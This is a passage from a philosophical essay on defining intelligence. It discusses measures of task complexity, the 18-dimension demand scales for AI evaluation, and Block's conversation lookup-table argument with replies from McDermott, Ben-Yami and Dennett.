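A more serious problem is that the best method may be a table. If a task has a finite number of situations, someone could in principle store all the answers in advance, so that each one takes a single look-up. This is easy for noughts and crosses. Chess also has a finite number of positions, so its fastest method is a table too, although nobody could build one. The same is true of an hour of typed conversation. If we ignore the storage required, all these tasks rank near the bottom in complexity, with the door codes.

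Parisi compares two approaches to chemistry that show the same trade-off. A chemist can predict how substances behave from valence theory and a table of measured values for the elements, which take longer to write down but little time to use. Calculating the same properties from quantum mechanics starts from a few basic formulas but takes far more computation. The time a task takes therefore depends on how much has been stored beforehand, so a minimum complexity requirement based on computing time must also limit storage.

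Computer scientists usually avoid the problem by studying how computing time grows as the inputs get larger, for example in chess on bigger and bigger boards, for which no finite table is enough. This is useful mathematics, but it changes the task, since chess players use a board with 64 squares. The best method for a task may also be unknown. In 1960, Andrey Kolmogorov conjectured that no method of multiplying large numbers could be fundamentally faster than the school method, but a student, Anatoly Karatsuba, found one within a week.

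### Difficulty for people

The most familiar measure of a task's complexity is how difficult people find it, judged by how many fail or how much time and effort the others need. This measure ranks proving a result in a mathematical Olympiad well above playing noughts and crosses, which is surely right. It also does not take into account how precisely a thermostat controls temperature.

Setting the minimum complexity by how many people fail at a task would wrongly count a calculator's arithmetic and exclude ordinary conversation. Few people can multiply two ten-digit numbers in their heads, but a calculator does it instantly. Almost every adult can recognise a friend's face or hold a conversation, which computers could not do for decades.

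Joseph Chen thinks this dependence on the solver is the most significant flaw in defining intelligence as the ability to solve complex problems. Using scissors takes most people little thought, so it seems a poor test of intelligence, but it may be much harder for a robot, depending on its hands and sensors. Psychologists have tried to make complex problems more realistic with simulated worlds, where the task might be to reach a certain revenue in a shop. Chen objects that these problems are also harder for some people than for others, and that differences in hardware make it even more difficult to compare people with AI. He gives the example of a man controlling a robot of superhuman strength and precision, who can solve more problems than he could without it but is no more intelligent.

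Chen concludes that "complex" is too inexact for a definition meant to compare people with machines. His argument works well against difficulty as a measure of complexity, but less well against the other measures. The number of positions in noughts and crosses doesn't depend on who is playing, and neither does the length of the shortest program that plays it. We can therefore define task complexity without mentioning a solver, but such definitions can rank thermostats as more complex than noughts and crosses, or door codes as more complex than chess.

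### Demand scales

*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) tries to find common units for difficulty by splitting it into 18 demands. Eleven concern mental abilities, such as logical reasoning, quantitative reasoning and understanding other minds. Five cover areas of knowledge. The other two are volume, or how long the task takes a competent person, and atypicality, or how unlikely the task is to have appeared before. Each scale runs from 0, for no demand, to "5+".

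In a well-known psychological test, Sally leaves a marble in a basket and Anne moves it to a box while Sally is away. The person taking the test must say where Sally will look for it. Zhou and colleagues suggest that this task might be at level 4 for understanding other minds and level 0 for quantitative reasoning, a difference that a single figure for difficulty would hide.

The levels on different scales are meant to be comparable because they all use the same rule of thumb that each level has about a tenth as many successful solvers as the one below. Zhou and colleagues started from the knowledge scales, where they also had levels of schooling in mind.

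| Level | Rough share of people who would answer correctly | Schooling |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nearly everyone | Elementary |
| 2 | 1 in 10 | Middle school |
| 3 | 1 in 100 | High school |
| 4 | 1 in 1,000 | Undergraduate |
| 5 | 1 in 10,000 | Graduate |

They also give a more formal version, which makes sense if the level is the number of zeros in the smallest group size (1, 10, 100 and so on) that would include a successful solver at least 95% of the time. Suppose one person in a hundred can answer a question. A random group of 100 has a 63% chance of including such a person, but a group of 1,000 will almost certainly include one, so the question is at level 3.

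Zhou and colleagues point out that ten simple additions, all of which must be right, are harder than one but need no more quantitative reasoning, because only the volume has increased. Much of the difficulty of multiplying ten-digit numbers also comes from volume, because people lose track over many easy steps. A minimum that applied only to the eleven mental abilities, and not to volume, could therefore exclude a calculator and still admit an Olympiad proof. It could also exclude the door codes, if we classify them as pure knowledge.

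To test the scales, Zhou and colleagues had the language model GPT-4o rate 16,108 questions from 20 existing collections. Its ratings agreed well with those five people had settled on for a sample of the questions. They then used the ratings to predict which questions each of 15 language models would get right. Given one question a model got right and one it got wrong, guessing would identify which was which 50% of the time. The predictions did so about 84% of the time on average for questions from collections used to fit them, and 75% for questions from collections that were not.

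This is good evidence that the scales measure something real about how hard questions are for language models. Microsoft's article about the project, *ADeLe*, reports that the same model can score above 90% on one supposed test of reasoning and below 15% on another, because the tests make very different demands. *Scales++* (2025) reuses sixteen of the dimensions to choose smaller sets of test questions.

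The units are still based on how many people would succeed. Nobody gave the questions to 100,000 people, so the shares in the table are estimates built into the rating instructions. Level 6 is twice as demanding as level 3 only on a logarithmic scale, since by the rule of thumb a thousand times fewer people would succeed at level 6. In the supplement to the *Nature* version of the paper, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that all such classifications are "culture-laden", partly because people have to be able to understand them. Language models learn from what people write, so it isn't surprising that how hard people find a task helps to predict the models' mistakes. We have much less reason to expect this of slime moulds, or of machines built in other ways.

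### Is any cut-off arbitrary?

Even with perfect scales for measuring complexity, someone would have to choose the minimum, and it is hard to see why it should be 3 and not 2.9. Many useful distinctions have this problem. A country that sets the age of adulthood at 18 could have chosen 17 or 19, but it couldn't sensibly have chosen 4. Similarly, the exact minimum complexity can be arbitrary within a range, even if there are good reasons to set it above what a thermostat does and below Olympiad proofs.

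A definition could also leave the boundary vague. "Tall" has no exact minimum height, but we can still use it for basketball players and children. If calculators are borderline cases of intelligence, that may accurately reflect how people use the word. Vagueness matters more when something like a law or a scientific comparison depends on the answer. Chen wants a definition for scientific comparison, and he takes his standards from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, who wanted scientific concepts to be exact and useful for stating general laws. One of Carnap's examples is "fish", which used to include whales until zoologists adopted a narrower concept that fitted what they had discovered about animals.

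No comparable discovery shows where to set the minimum task complexity. If researchers found that some ability appeared suddenly at level 3, that would be a reason to set it there, but the curves that Zhou and colleagues fit to their results show success falling gradually as demands rise.

I think we can tolerate a vague cut-off, but disagreement about the order of the tasks is more damaging.

The door codes are more complex than chess by one measure and less complex by another, so raising or lowering the minimum complexity can't resolve the disagreement. Height doesn't have this problem, because people who disagree about how tall someone must be to count as tall can still agree on who is taller.

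### Raising the bar

People also tend to stop seeing a task as a sign of intelligence once machines can do it. Aalto University calls this the AI effect and quotes John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research: "As soon as it works, no one calls it AI anymore." Calculators once seemed to have a kind of mechanical intelligence, and software that read printed text was advanced research in the 1960s and 1970s. Chess seemed to require deep intelligence until Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. Phones now play better than any human, but few people regard their chess programs as real AI.

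If the minimum requirement measures task complexity, a machine's success gives no reason to raise it. Deep Blue's victory over Kasparov did not change the number of possible positions in chess or how hard people found the game. Someone who stopped counting chess as complex enough after that victory must have been using a different standard. They may have valued chess because it was mysterious, which is a poor reason. Or they may have assumed that anything able to play chess well must think as people do, and changed their minds when they learnt how Deep Blue worked. The second reaction is reasonable, but it concerns the machine's method, not the complexity of the task.

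Adding harder tests does not raise the minimum complexity required of a task. Zhou and colleagues found few good questions above level 5 and propose a second set of ratings, from 5 to "10+", for the hardest questions. This would extend the scale without changing the level of any easier task.

### Degrees without a threshold

We could avoid choosing a cut-off by saying that intelligence comes in degrees, and that the thermostat has a little, the wasp has more and a mathematician has a lot. Barack and Jaegle come close to this view. They set a low minimum for being able to do a task at all, and above it they think intelligence covers everything from "dismal performance" to the best possible. But they deny that one scale can compare all agents, because each agent's intelligence is specific to particular tasks and surroundings.

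Measuring intelligence by degree suits many purposes better than setting a threshold. An employer choosing software wants to know how well it handles demanding work, and learning only that it is "intelligent" wouldn't help much. Measuring by degree also removes the pressure to decide whether calculators are intelligent. But it implies that a thermostat is slightly intelligent, which some people will find harmless and others absurd. Block distinguishes a threshold sense of intelligence, which concerns whether a machine has any thought or reason at all. Someone asking that question may feel that a very low score doesn't answer it.

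Treating intelligence as a matter of degree doesn't remove the need to measure task complexity either, because we still have to decide whether a system that knows a million door codes ranks above one that plays chess. And if the score depends only on which tasks a system can perform and how well, a lookup table gets the same score as anyone who gives the same answers.

### Tables for hard tasks

A modest bar on task complexity keeps out the booklet of noughts-and-crosses moves, as it does the classroom multiplication square.

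A table could store the correct answer to each of the 16,108 questions that Zhou and colleagues used. It would have fewer than four times as many entries as the noughts-and-crosses table and would easily fit on a phone. Many of the questions are at level 4 or 5 on at least one scale. If someone tested the table on the full set, Zhou and colleagues' method would give it an ability above 5 on all 18 scales. The atypicality scale wouldn't prevent this, because it rates how unusual a question is, and the table stores answers to the unusual questions too.

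If the questions are only a sample and the real task is to answer any question of these kinds, the table lacks the capability, and we don't need the complexity requirement to exclude it. This argument doesn't exclude the conversation table, which has no gaps. Raising the minimum complexity of the task doesn't exclude it either, because any minimum high enough to do so would also deny a person credit for the same conversation.

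## The lookup table that answers like a person

The idea behind the conversation table goes back at least to 1956, when Claude Shannon and John McCarthy, in their edited collection *Automata Studies*, considered a machine that holds a reply to every possible input. It could satisfy Turing's test by looking up what to say, but that isn't what most people mean by thinking. Shannon and McCarthy concluded that a definition of thinking must involve "something relating to the manner in which the machine arrives at its responses". McDermott (2013) quotes this remark in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*. He adds that James Culbertson described some rather different robots in the same collection and called them "uneconomical", which McDermott considers a great understatement.

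Shannon and McCarthy mentioned their machine only in passing. Twenty-five years later, Block described in detail how such a machine could work, and used it to argue that no capacity for intelligent behaviour is enough to make something intelligent.

### Building the machine

Block's machine takes part in an hour-long Turing test. Typing speed and the number of keys on a keyboard are limited, so two parties could type only finitely many texts between them in that time. Most are gibberish. A very large team of programmers goes through them all and keeps those that read as a conversation in which the second party's remarks are sensible, whatever the first party types. The team needs judgement, because a nonsensical reply is sensible if the conversation opens with "Let's see you talk nonsense".

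To make the replies convincing, the programmers will probably have to imagine a definite person. Block suggests his Aunt Bertha, whose nephew has brought her to a room with a teletype and asked her to answer silly questions. The machine stores the finished conversations on tape and follows a simple routine:

1. When the judge types an opening remark, the machine finds all the stored conversations that begin with it.
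2. It picks one of them at random and types out the second remark.
3. When the judge answers, the machine finds all the conversations that begin with the three remarks so far, picks one at random and types out the fourth.
4. It continues in this way until the hour is up.

In another version, the programmers arrange the conversations as a tree. They write one reply to each possible opening remark, then one reply to each remark that the judge could make next, and so on. Conversations that begin in the same way share a branch, which avoids a lot of repetition. If the judge could choose from only three remarks at each turn, and the conversation had three exchanges, there would be 27 possible conversations. Listing them all in full would take 81 replies, but the tree needs only 39 (3 + 9 + 27).

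McDermott draws a small part of such a tree. If the judge opens with "It's so sunny today", the machine finds this among the opening remarks and sends the one reply stored below it, "Gee, the forecast was for rain." If the judge then types "Yes, I lied.", the machine searches only the remarks that branch from its own reply and finds the answer "I guess I pass the first part of the test!"

If the judge had opened with "Looks like rain", the machine would have gone down a different branch and replied "My garden can use it!" The judge could still say "Yes, I lied", but the lie would now be about rain, so the programmers would have to write a different answer. The machine seems to remember what the judge has said because its position in the tree depends on every remark so far.

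The tree also has to include replies to nonsense. In *The Mind as the Software of the Brain*, Block renames the aunt "Bubbles" and has the judge tell her to explain general relativity. She replies, "Ask my nephew, he's the professor." When the judge then types "xyxyxyxyxyxyxy!", she says that her nephew warned her to expect some weird messages.

McDermott notes that the table must store the timing of each reply as well as its words. If the judge asked Aunt Bertha for 347 + 702 and then for 40,803 divided by 203, she would probably take longer over the division, so a machine that answered both equally fast would be recognizable as a machine. Each stored reply therefore needs a list of times, in milliseconds, at which to type its characters, so that Aunt Bertha appears to pause to calculate.

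### The argument

Block argues from two premises to a conclusion:

1. The conversation table has the capacity to reply sensibly to whatever the judge types.
2. The conversation table is not intelligent.
3. Therefore, the capacity to reply sensibly is not sufficient for intelligence.

If both premises are true, the conclusion must be true. Block also infers psychologism, the view that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the internal processing that produces it. The argument means that a definition by capability has to rely on the complexity requirement to exclude the table.

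The first premise requires only that the table be conceivable, and nothing in its description is contradictory. The table would be too large to exist, but a definition has to hold in imaginary cases too. Block compares intelligence with being a bachelor. Even a universe with very different laws of physics would contain no married bachelors, because "bachelor" means an unmarried man. Likewise, if "intelligent" simply meant "able to pass the Turing test", no possible universe could contain an unintelligent thing that passed it.

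Block thinks the argument extends to all behaviour. He imagines Martians whose eyes work like film cameras and send the brain a series of pictures made of black and white dots. Nobody would call the Martians unintelligent just because they had such eyes. A three-by-three grid of dots allows only 512 pictures, and so 262,144 sequences of two pictures. Finer grids and longer sequences give enormous but still finite numbers, so programmers could in principle list every sequence and store a movement to go with it. A robot with such a table could save a penalty kick and also hold a conversation.

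McDermott doubts that anyone can specify the robot's table clearly enough to conceive of it. If a jet flew overhead, the robot might need to comment on the noise, so its table would have to cover everything that could happen in the neighbourhood. His doubt doesn't apply to a table for typed conversation, which is all the argument requires.

### Borrowed intelligence

The second premise is more open to question. In his original paper, Block says the machine "has the intelligence of a toaster". In the later version, he compares it to a jukebox, a better comparison because a jukebox can produce brilliant music without being a musician. His first reason for denying that the table is intelligent is that all the intelligence it shows belongs to the programmers.

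An obvious objection is that any machine's intelligence could be credited to its programmers. Block replies that a machine with general methods for learning and solving problems would have its own intelligence, even though people gave it those methods, just as a child's intelligence belongs to the child, however much the parents did to produce it. But when the conversation table produces a pun, one of the programmers had already thought of that pun as a reply to that exact conversation. McDermott agrees that programs can go beyond their programmers. For example, a game-playing program may find a way to force a win that its programmer could never have seen.

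If you talk to a clever friend over a two-way radio, the radio emits sensible replies to whatever you say, but it is only relaying what your friend says. Block regards the conversation table as a similar conduit for its programmers' intelligence. Your friend has to hear your questions, though, whereas the programmers receive no signal from the judge. They could all have died before the test began, and the table would answer just as well. The first premise is therefore true of the table but would be false of the radio.

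Block's other example is a chess player named Jones, who plays two grandmasters at once. He plays Black against one and White against the other. When the grandmaster playing White moves, Jones makes the same move on the other board, then copies the second grandmaster's reply back to the first board. The grandmasters are really playing each other. Jones, who read about the method in a comic book, seems brilliant until somebody discovers what he is doing. The philosopher Georges Rey told Block that the story is true.

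Since the two games are identical, Jones must either win one and lose the other or draw both. Breaking even against two grandmasters is still an extraordinary result. Learning his method changes our opinion of him, even though his moves are the same. Block takes this to show that the ordinary concept of intelligence already allows for misleading performances. To the extent that a performance only reflects someone else's intelligence, it isn't evidence of the performer's own.

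The example shows this about performance but not about capability. If the grandmasters went home, Jones would play no better than he did before he read the comic, so he lacks the capability to play like a grandmaster. A definition based on capability would exclude him without a complexity requirement. Like the radio, he depends on other people to respond during the game.

A man with an exceptional memory is a closer match for the table. Block imagines that a team of brilliant philosophers writes out strings of conversation for the man to memorise. He can then hold a brilliant philosophical conversation on his own, but the brilliance is still the philosophers'. Similarly, an English speaker might memorise replies in Chinese without understanding a word of them.

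Both of these people are capable of some thought. Block points out that someone who wants to look clever, and who realises that memorising conversations will achieve this, has at least some thought or reason. He is intelligent in the threshold sense, although he may not be very intelligent in the comparative sense. The machine has no such plan, and once we discount its conversation, we have no other evidence that it thinks.

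### A table that nobody wrote

In a footnote, Block considers a table that came into existence by a cosmic accident, without any programmers. He thinks it would be just as unintelligent as the programmers' table, although its replies would not echo anybody's intelligence. The argument therefore no longer depends on the programmers. Both tables are unintelligent because their processing is "of the most elementary sort". The programmers explain only why their table seems intelligent, and an accident explains why the other one does.

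The accidental table would give sensible replies in every test, so it has the capability, unlike someone who happens to get full marks once by tossing coins. Similarly, a wrongly cut key that happens to fit your front door will open it every time.

McDermott considers what other lookup tables might arise by accident. One would respond to any mathematical conjecture of reasonable length with a proof or a counterexample, printing an hour's worth at a time if necessary. Another would compose symphonies in the style of Mozart or Beethoven. Almost all accidental tables would print only gibberish.

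The second premise is harder to defend if the table came about by cosmic accident. The examples of the radio and the chess player are persuasive because they show whose intelligence produced the performance. Nobody's intelligence produced the accidental table, so they don't support the premise in this case. The only remaining reason to deny that the table is intelligent is that finding a match and returning the next remark is too simple a process to count as intelligence.

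According to McDermott, almost everyone who hears the argument accepts its conclusion. He quotes the philosopher Robert Kirk, who says the matching clearly requires no intelligence, and David Braddon-Mitchell and Frank Jackson, whose clearest intuition is that the machine "completely lacks intelligence and understanding".

But Block says little about what the table lacks. He calls it "richness" of information processing, suggests that it may have something to do with applying abstract principles of learning and problem-solving, and wishes he could say more. In his defence, he argues that if a definition of life implied that paper clips were alive, we could reject it without having a better one. This is reasonable, but paper clips are a much easier case because we have all handled them, whereas nobody has ever watched something hold a good conversation for an hour by a method known to be trivial.

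### A new meaning for "intelligent"?

We normally judge whether something is intelligent by what it can do, so someone might object that Block is just giving the word a new meaning that includes a condition on what happens inside. He replies, in part, that the chess player already shows that behaviour can mislead us about intelligence in the ordinary sense.

The other part comes from the philosopher Hilary Putnam's account of words for natural kinds. We could define water as the colourless, tasteless liquid in lakes and oceans, but chemists discovered that water is H₂O. If they found a liquid that looked and tasted the same but had a different composition, they could deny that it was water without changing the meaning of the word. Block suggests that "intelligent" may work similarly, so something could meet all the usual standards for intelligence without being intelligent.

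This reply could be called chauvinist. If intelligence is whatever kind of processing goes on in human heads, creatures with very different heads might not count as intelligent. They might have their own word, "shmintelligence", for the processing in their heads, and it wouldn't apply to us. Block's imagined critic asks, "And who is to say that intelligence is any better than shmintelligence?"

Block replies that a mere difference in processing doesn't matter. He imagines that we trade with Martians, enjoy their films and publish their articles in our journals, then find out that their minds work differently from ours. One kind of mind might draw inferences directly from English sentences, while the other first translates them into a language that makes their logical form obvious. Block says it would be "crude human chauvinism" to conclude that the Martians weren't intelligent. He excludes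 the table because it processes information unintelligently, not because it does so differently from us.

The two replies don't fit together very well, because if "intelligent" applied only to the kind of processing found in human beings, the Martians could fail to qualify. In another footnote, Block says he would argue that the word applies to whatever kind our own processing belongs to, unless that processing falls below a minimum that is part of the concept. He compares this with tigers, which might conceivably turn out to be robots but couldn't turn out to be ideas. He thinks machines that search through stored conversations fall below the minimum. This minimum excludes the table, and the comparison with water adds very little to the argument. Block has in effect proposed a complexity requirement for the processing, without saying how to measure it.

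A critic could ask what Block would say if humans turned out to be conversation tables. Block admits he isn't sure, but he compares the question to asking an atheist, "What if you turned out to be God?" An atheist can accept that God would exist in that case and remain an atheist.

### McDermott's optimised mind

McDermott rejects the second premise. He claims to show only that nobody is entitled to dismiss the possibility that the table is intelligent. He thinks people dismiss it because they imagine the wrong sort of table, so he begins with three ground rules.

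First, the table must be complete. If the judge types "My name is Pradeep" and later asks for the name, McDermott does not let the program store the name in one place and insert it wherever a reply needs it, though this would avoid a separate set of branches for every name. A few such tricks would hardly shrink the table, and using enough of them to make it manageable would amount to solving the hard problems of AI research. He suspects that many people who believe a trivial program could pass the test are really imagining a chatbot with more tricks.

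The second rule is that the table must not come from people acting out all the conversations in advance, as it does in Block's description. McDermott argues for this rule with a series of cases. It would obviously be cheating if an actor sat at the keyboard and pretended to be Aunt Bertha. It would still be cheating if a crowd of actors each recorded a reply to one possible remark beforehand, and the machine played back the reply that fitted what the judge typed. The actors could work two remarks ahead of the judge, or three, and so on until they had recorded the whole table before the test began. McDermott sees no point at which the judge stops talking to the actors, so he regards the finished table as a recording of their thoughts.

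However, while the actors are only a few remarks ahead, they need to know what the judge has typed so that they can work on the right branches, but once they have recorded everything, they need nothing from the judge. This is a possible dividing line, and Block draws the line at the same place when he distinguishes the table from the radio. Even if McDermott is right that this difference doesn't matter, his second rule does not support the view that a table written by actors is intelligent. It suggests that the capacity to converse belongs to the actors, which would make the first premise false of that table.

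The third rule is that we must allow that a computer program could model a human mind, except perhaps for conscious experience. McDermott observes that much of cognitive science works on this assumption. Anyone who rejects it already believes that no program could be intelligent, so they don't need an argument about lookup tables.

Given these rules, McDermott describes another way to make the table. He starts with a program that models Aunt Bertha and is as intelligent as she is. It stores facts, such as her husband's name, in a knowledge base, and it runs in a loop. Each time, it reads a remark, uses the knowledge base to work out a reply, and updates the knowledge base.

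He then transforms the program with methods similar to those of an optimising compiler, which is software that rewrites programs to make them run faster. Compilers sometimes "unroll" a loop by writing out several rounds in full, so that the computer has fewer decisions to make. Unrolling Aunt Bertha completely takes five steps:

1. Add a countdown to the loop so that it stops when the hour is up. The loop can now run only a limited number of times.
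2. After the instruction to read the judge's remark, add a separate branch for every remark that the judge could type.
3. Within each branch, the remark and the contents of the knowledge base are now fixed. Work out the reply in advance, settle any random choices, and replace all the instructions for working it out with an instruction to print it.
4. Each branch leads to another round of the loop, with an updated knowledge base. Treat that round in the same way, and continue until every branch has run out of time.
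5. Rearrange the branches into one long list of rules, each of which gives the judge's remarks so far and the reply to print.

This list is the conversation table. Its rules don't need to include Aunt Bertha's side of the conversation, because what the judge typed determines her earlier replies. The original program stored her husband's name, Herb, in its knowledge base, whereas the table has no knowledge base and has "Herb" written into a huge number of separate replies. McDermott says that the transformation needs no thought or creativity, so it satisfies the second rule. He then asks at what point the program stopped being intelligent, given that its abilities never changed. He finds no plausible point and concludes that if the original program had mental states, so does the table.

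### Does the transformation preserve intelligence?

In a much smaller example, the judge types a number from 1 to 3, then another, and the program replies each time with the total so far. It stores the total and adds each new number to it. After the same five steps, the program becomes a list of twelve rules: three for the first number and nine for the possible pairs. One rule is "if the judge typed 2 and then 3, print 5". It gives the same answers as before but no longer stores a total or adds anything.

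A compiler must preserve a program's results, but it can change how the program reaches them. If intelligence depends only on results, compiling a program into a lookup table preserves its intelligence, but it isn't guaranteed to if intelligence also depends on how a system reaches its results, as Block believes. McDermott remarks that compilers make this sort of change all the time. But an ordinary compiler leaves most of the work for the program to do when it runs, while a compiler that produces a lookup table leaves only the matching.

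The lack of an obvious stopping point also doesn't prove that nothing is lost. A man who loses one hair at a time eventually goes bald, even if no single hair makes the difference between bald and not bald.

The third step is a plausible place to look. Once the remark and the knowledge base are fixed, working out the reply in advance amounts to running the program. To complete the table, the compiler therefore has to run the model of Aunt Bertha through every conversation she could have. McDermott assumes that the model has a mind, even if the compiler is mindless. The finished table looks like a recording of what the model thought, and his second rule disqualifies a recording of what actors thought. He could answer that the model and the table are the same program at different stages, while actors and their recordings are different things. But that answer assumes that the program keeps whatever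 made it intelligent, which is the point in dispute.

Block could also object to the starting point. He imagines a robot containing a small person who reads only Chinese and has a manual, in Chinese, that describes your psychology. When someone asks the robot who its favourite philosopher is, the person works out from a description of the sounds that you would say "Heraclitus", and makes the robot say it. Block doubts that the robot is thinking your thoughts. But he accepts that some symbol-manipulating systems are intelligent, and his test is whether the causal relations among their states match those among our mental states.

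This test gives a reason to think that the unrolled program has lost something. In the original model, one stored fact about Herb can affect many different replies and combine with other facts, much as a belief does. In the table, each reply is stored separately, so changing one mention of Herb would leave the others unchanged. Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson similarly object that the states behind the table's early replies play the wrong kind of role in causing its later ones. McDermott answers that the roles differ only in detail. He says that, for a single hour, Aunt Bertha's belief about Herb is just a huge but finite set of facts about what she would say in each conversation.

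McDermott is more convincing about a mistake people make when they picture the table. Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson compare it to someone who can find a square root only by looking it up, and who therefore doesn't fully understand what a square root is. McDermott objects that this treats one part of a computer, the look-up routine, as if it were a person. We don't expect any single part of a brain to understand square roots either. If the table has any memories, they include the three sums the judge set but not looking up the answers, just as people don't remember sending signals from one part of the brain to another.

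McDermott also has a shorter argument against judging the table by its shape. Any computer that runs for an hour passes through a limited number of states, and a complicated program will almost certainly never return to an earlier one. We could therefore draw everything an intelligent program might do in an hour as a tree, with a branch for each input. The tree wouldn't show how the program gets from one state to the next, which might involve a lot of reasoning. This is a good reason not to call something trivial merely because a tree describes it. But Block specifies how his machine gets from one state to the next, and McDermott accepts that he needs the unrolling argument for that machine.

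The cosmic accident is a problem for McDermott too, because a table formed by chance could match the unrolled Aunt Bertha entry for entry. If only the unrolled table is intelligent, two identical machines differ in intelligence because of their histories. If both are intelligent, the transformation isn't what makes the table intelligent, and any complete table of sensible replies would be intelligent too. McDermott leans towards the second view, since he asks how we could dismiss the possibility that a table able to pass the test is an optimised version of a mind.

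Block's conclusion still holds after McDermott's reply, but it is less certain than the comparison with a toaster suggests. McDermott shows that the simplicity of the look-up routine doesn't settle whether the machine is intelligent, because the routine is only a small part of the machine. But he doesn't show that giving the same answers is enough to make a program intelligent once it has stopped working anything out.

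### Ben-Yami and the table's behaviour

In *Behaviorism and psychologism* (2005), the philosopher Hanoch Ben-Yami agrees with Block that the machine lacks intelligence, but he attributes this to the nature of its linguistic behaviour rather than its internal processes. He even thinks the example supports a version of behaviourism, the view that psychological concepts concern what people and other systems do, not what happens inside them. He cites Ludwig Wittgenstein for the idea that, as far as psychology is concerned, there may be "chaos inside".

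The table types exactly what an intelligent person might type, but there is more than one way to describe what someone does with words. A man who repeats witty remarks that a friend whispers in his ear produces the same sounds as a witty man, but the friend is making the jokes. Similarly, we could say that the table doesn't answer the judge's questions or tell the judge anything. It only passes on remarks that the programmers composed before anyone had asked. On this description, its behaviour differs from a person's even though a transcript would look the same, and we can say so without mentioning how the machine searches its tape.

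The cosmic accident is a problem for this way of developing Ben-Yami's view, because an accidental table has no programmers whose answers it could pass on. He might reply that in that case nobody is saying anything. He would then have to explain why the same words count as answers when they come from a person. If he explains that a person understands the question and works out a reply, he seems to bring back internal processes.

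If the table's strange origin is the reason it can't answer questions, that reason may exclude too much. McDermott mentions Swampman, an exact duplicate of the philosopher Donald Davidson that forms by chance in a swamp. Swampman would discuss philosophy just as Davidson did. Anyone who says the accidental table can't answer questions because of how it came about would have to say the same of Swampman, at least at first.

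The table would also answer some questions badly, such as those about recent events, but these gaps don't show that its behaviour is unintelligent. Block considers the question "What do you think of the latest events in the Mid-East?" A table that the programmers completed last year would contain nothing about those events. Robinson Crusoe wouldn't know about them either after many years on his island, but he would still be intelligent, and the programmers could choose to imitate someone like him.

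If Ben-Yami is right, Block hasn't shown that internal processing matters, because behaviour would be enough to distinguish the table from a person. But Ben-Yami must still accept the narrower conclusion that being able to produce the right words isn't sufficient for intelligence, because he agrees that the machine can respond as an intelligent person would and that it isn't intelligent.

His view would also change how a definition by capability treats the table. If answering a question involves more than producing suitable words, the table can't perform the task of conversation, and the definition doesn't need a complexity requirement to exclude it. But an examiner could no longer tell from a transcript whether the task had been performed, since the table's transcript could match a person's word for word.

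## Which kind of complexity a lookup table lacks

Block thinks the conversation table lacks "richness" of information processing, but the table is very large. Choi estimates the description length (the number of bits needed to specify a system) of a small version, which stores a reply to every conversation of 100 words from a vocabulary of 10,000. There are 10⁴⁰⁰ such conversations, most of them gibberish. Each reply is 100 words long and takes about 1,300 bits, so the table takes about 10⁴⁰³ bits. By his estimates, specifying long multiplication takes about 800 bits, and the synapses of a human brain hold about 10¹⁴ bits. The table therefore meets any minimum description length that a person meets.

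Measuring complexity by the shortest possible description doesn't exclude the conversation table either, because a short rule can generate a large table. A short routine can turn any program for an hour's conversation into a table by running the program on every possible input, much as McDermott unrolls his model of Aunt Bertha. Another short routine can turn the table back into a program that looks up its replies. The shortest description of the table is therefore about as long as the shortest program that gives the same replies, so if that program meets the minimum, the table does too.

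A maximum size would rule out the conversation table but not a light switch. If the table lacks some kind of complexity, we have to look for it by comparing the table's size, or the work it does, with what it achieves.

### Enough work for each answer

Šekrst and Skansi (2021), in *Is Complexity Important for Philosophy of Mind?*, describe a child who multiplies 771 by 81 using the single-digit products she knows by heart. If she had memorised every product of two numbers up to 999, nearly a million of them, she would have nothing left to work out. They say that such a huge table computes but doesn't really solve the problem, because the code already contains all the actual computation.

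This suggests that a system should have to do more than a single look-up for each answer, but it is easy to add work to a table. Suppose the programmers store every reply in a cipher that takes a million steps of arithmetic to undo. The machine needs all of these steps to avoid typing nonsense, yet nobody who thought the plain table unintelligent would change their mind because of a cipher. Counting only the work that goes into choosing a reply doesn't help, since the programmers could scramble the locations of the replies as well. We could require the right kind of work, but we would then have to explain what that kind is, and the amount wouldn't matter much anymore.

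Requiring a minimum amount of work also penalises expertise. A beginner finds 3 × 4 by adding 3 four times, whereas an older child remembers 12. Choi points out that a system that took minutes to work out 3 × 4 would seem less intelligent than one that answered in a second. Šekrst and Skansi similarly think that people would more readily attribute intelligence to a fast answer that used a vast memory than to a slow one that used little memory. People seem to care about the work a system can do when it has no stored answer. An older child who forgets the product can still add 3 four times, which the classroom multiplication square can't do.

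### No exponential explosion

The computer scientists Allen Newell and Herbert Simon thought that the job of intelligence was to stop searches from growing exponentially. Growth is exponential when each extra step in a task multiplies the resources the task needs. If a judge can choose from only three remarks at each turn, a tree of conversations needs 39 replies for three exchanges, 88,572 for ten and more than five billion for twenty. The work in long multiplication grows much more slowly, from 100 single-digit products for two ten-digit numbers to 400 for two twenty-digit numbers.

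At a conference in 1978, the philosopher Daniel Dennett used Newell and Simon's idea to object to the conversation table. According to Block, Dennett accepts an amended definition of intelligence as the capacity to respond sensibly in a way that "averts exponential explosion of search".

Block answers with a dilemma about the word "averts". If it means that the system postpones the explosion until after the task is over, the system can use methods whose demands grow exponentially, as long as the task is short enough for the resources to be available. The conversation table or something like it may then count as intelligent. If "averts" means that the system avoids exponential growth altogether, people may not count as intelligent, because human thinking may also rely on methods whose demands would explode if the task were longer.

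Block suggests limiting the conversation to Basic English, which has 850 words, or having the programmers imitate someone who gets bored, misreads questions or talks on regardless of what the judge types. He admits that all such tricks only postpone the explosion. Cutting the vocabulary from 10,000 words to 850 allows only about seven more words of conversation, because there are about as many 27-word strings from the smaller vocabulary as 20-word strings from the larger one.

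But Block doesn't need the table to be practical. If averting an explosion means having enough resources for the task, then the table would meet the condition in an imaginary universe with enough room for it, but not in ours. The definition would then have the strange result that the same machine, giving the same replies by the same method, is intelligent in one universe and unintelligent in the other.

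His worry about people is more speculative, since he claims only that the time human thinking takes might grow exponentially. Chess shows why this is possible. If each player has about 30 legal moves, looking four moves ahead means considering 810,000 sequences. Strong players ignore most of these, but nobody has shown that the time they need wouldn't grow exponentially if they looked much further ahead. If it did, we would hardly conclude that they were unintelligent.

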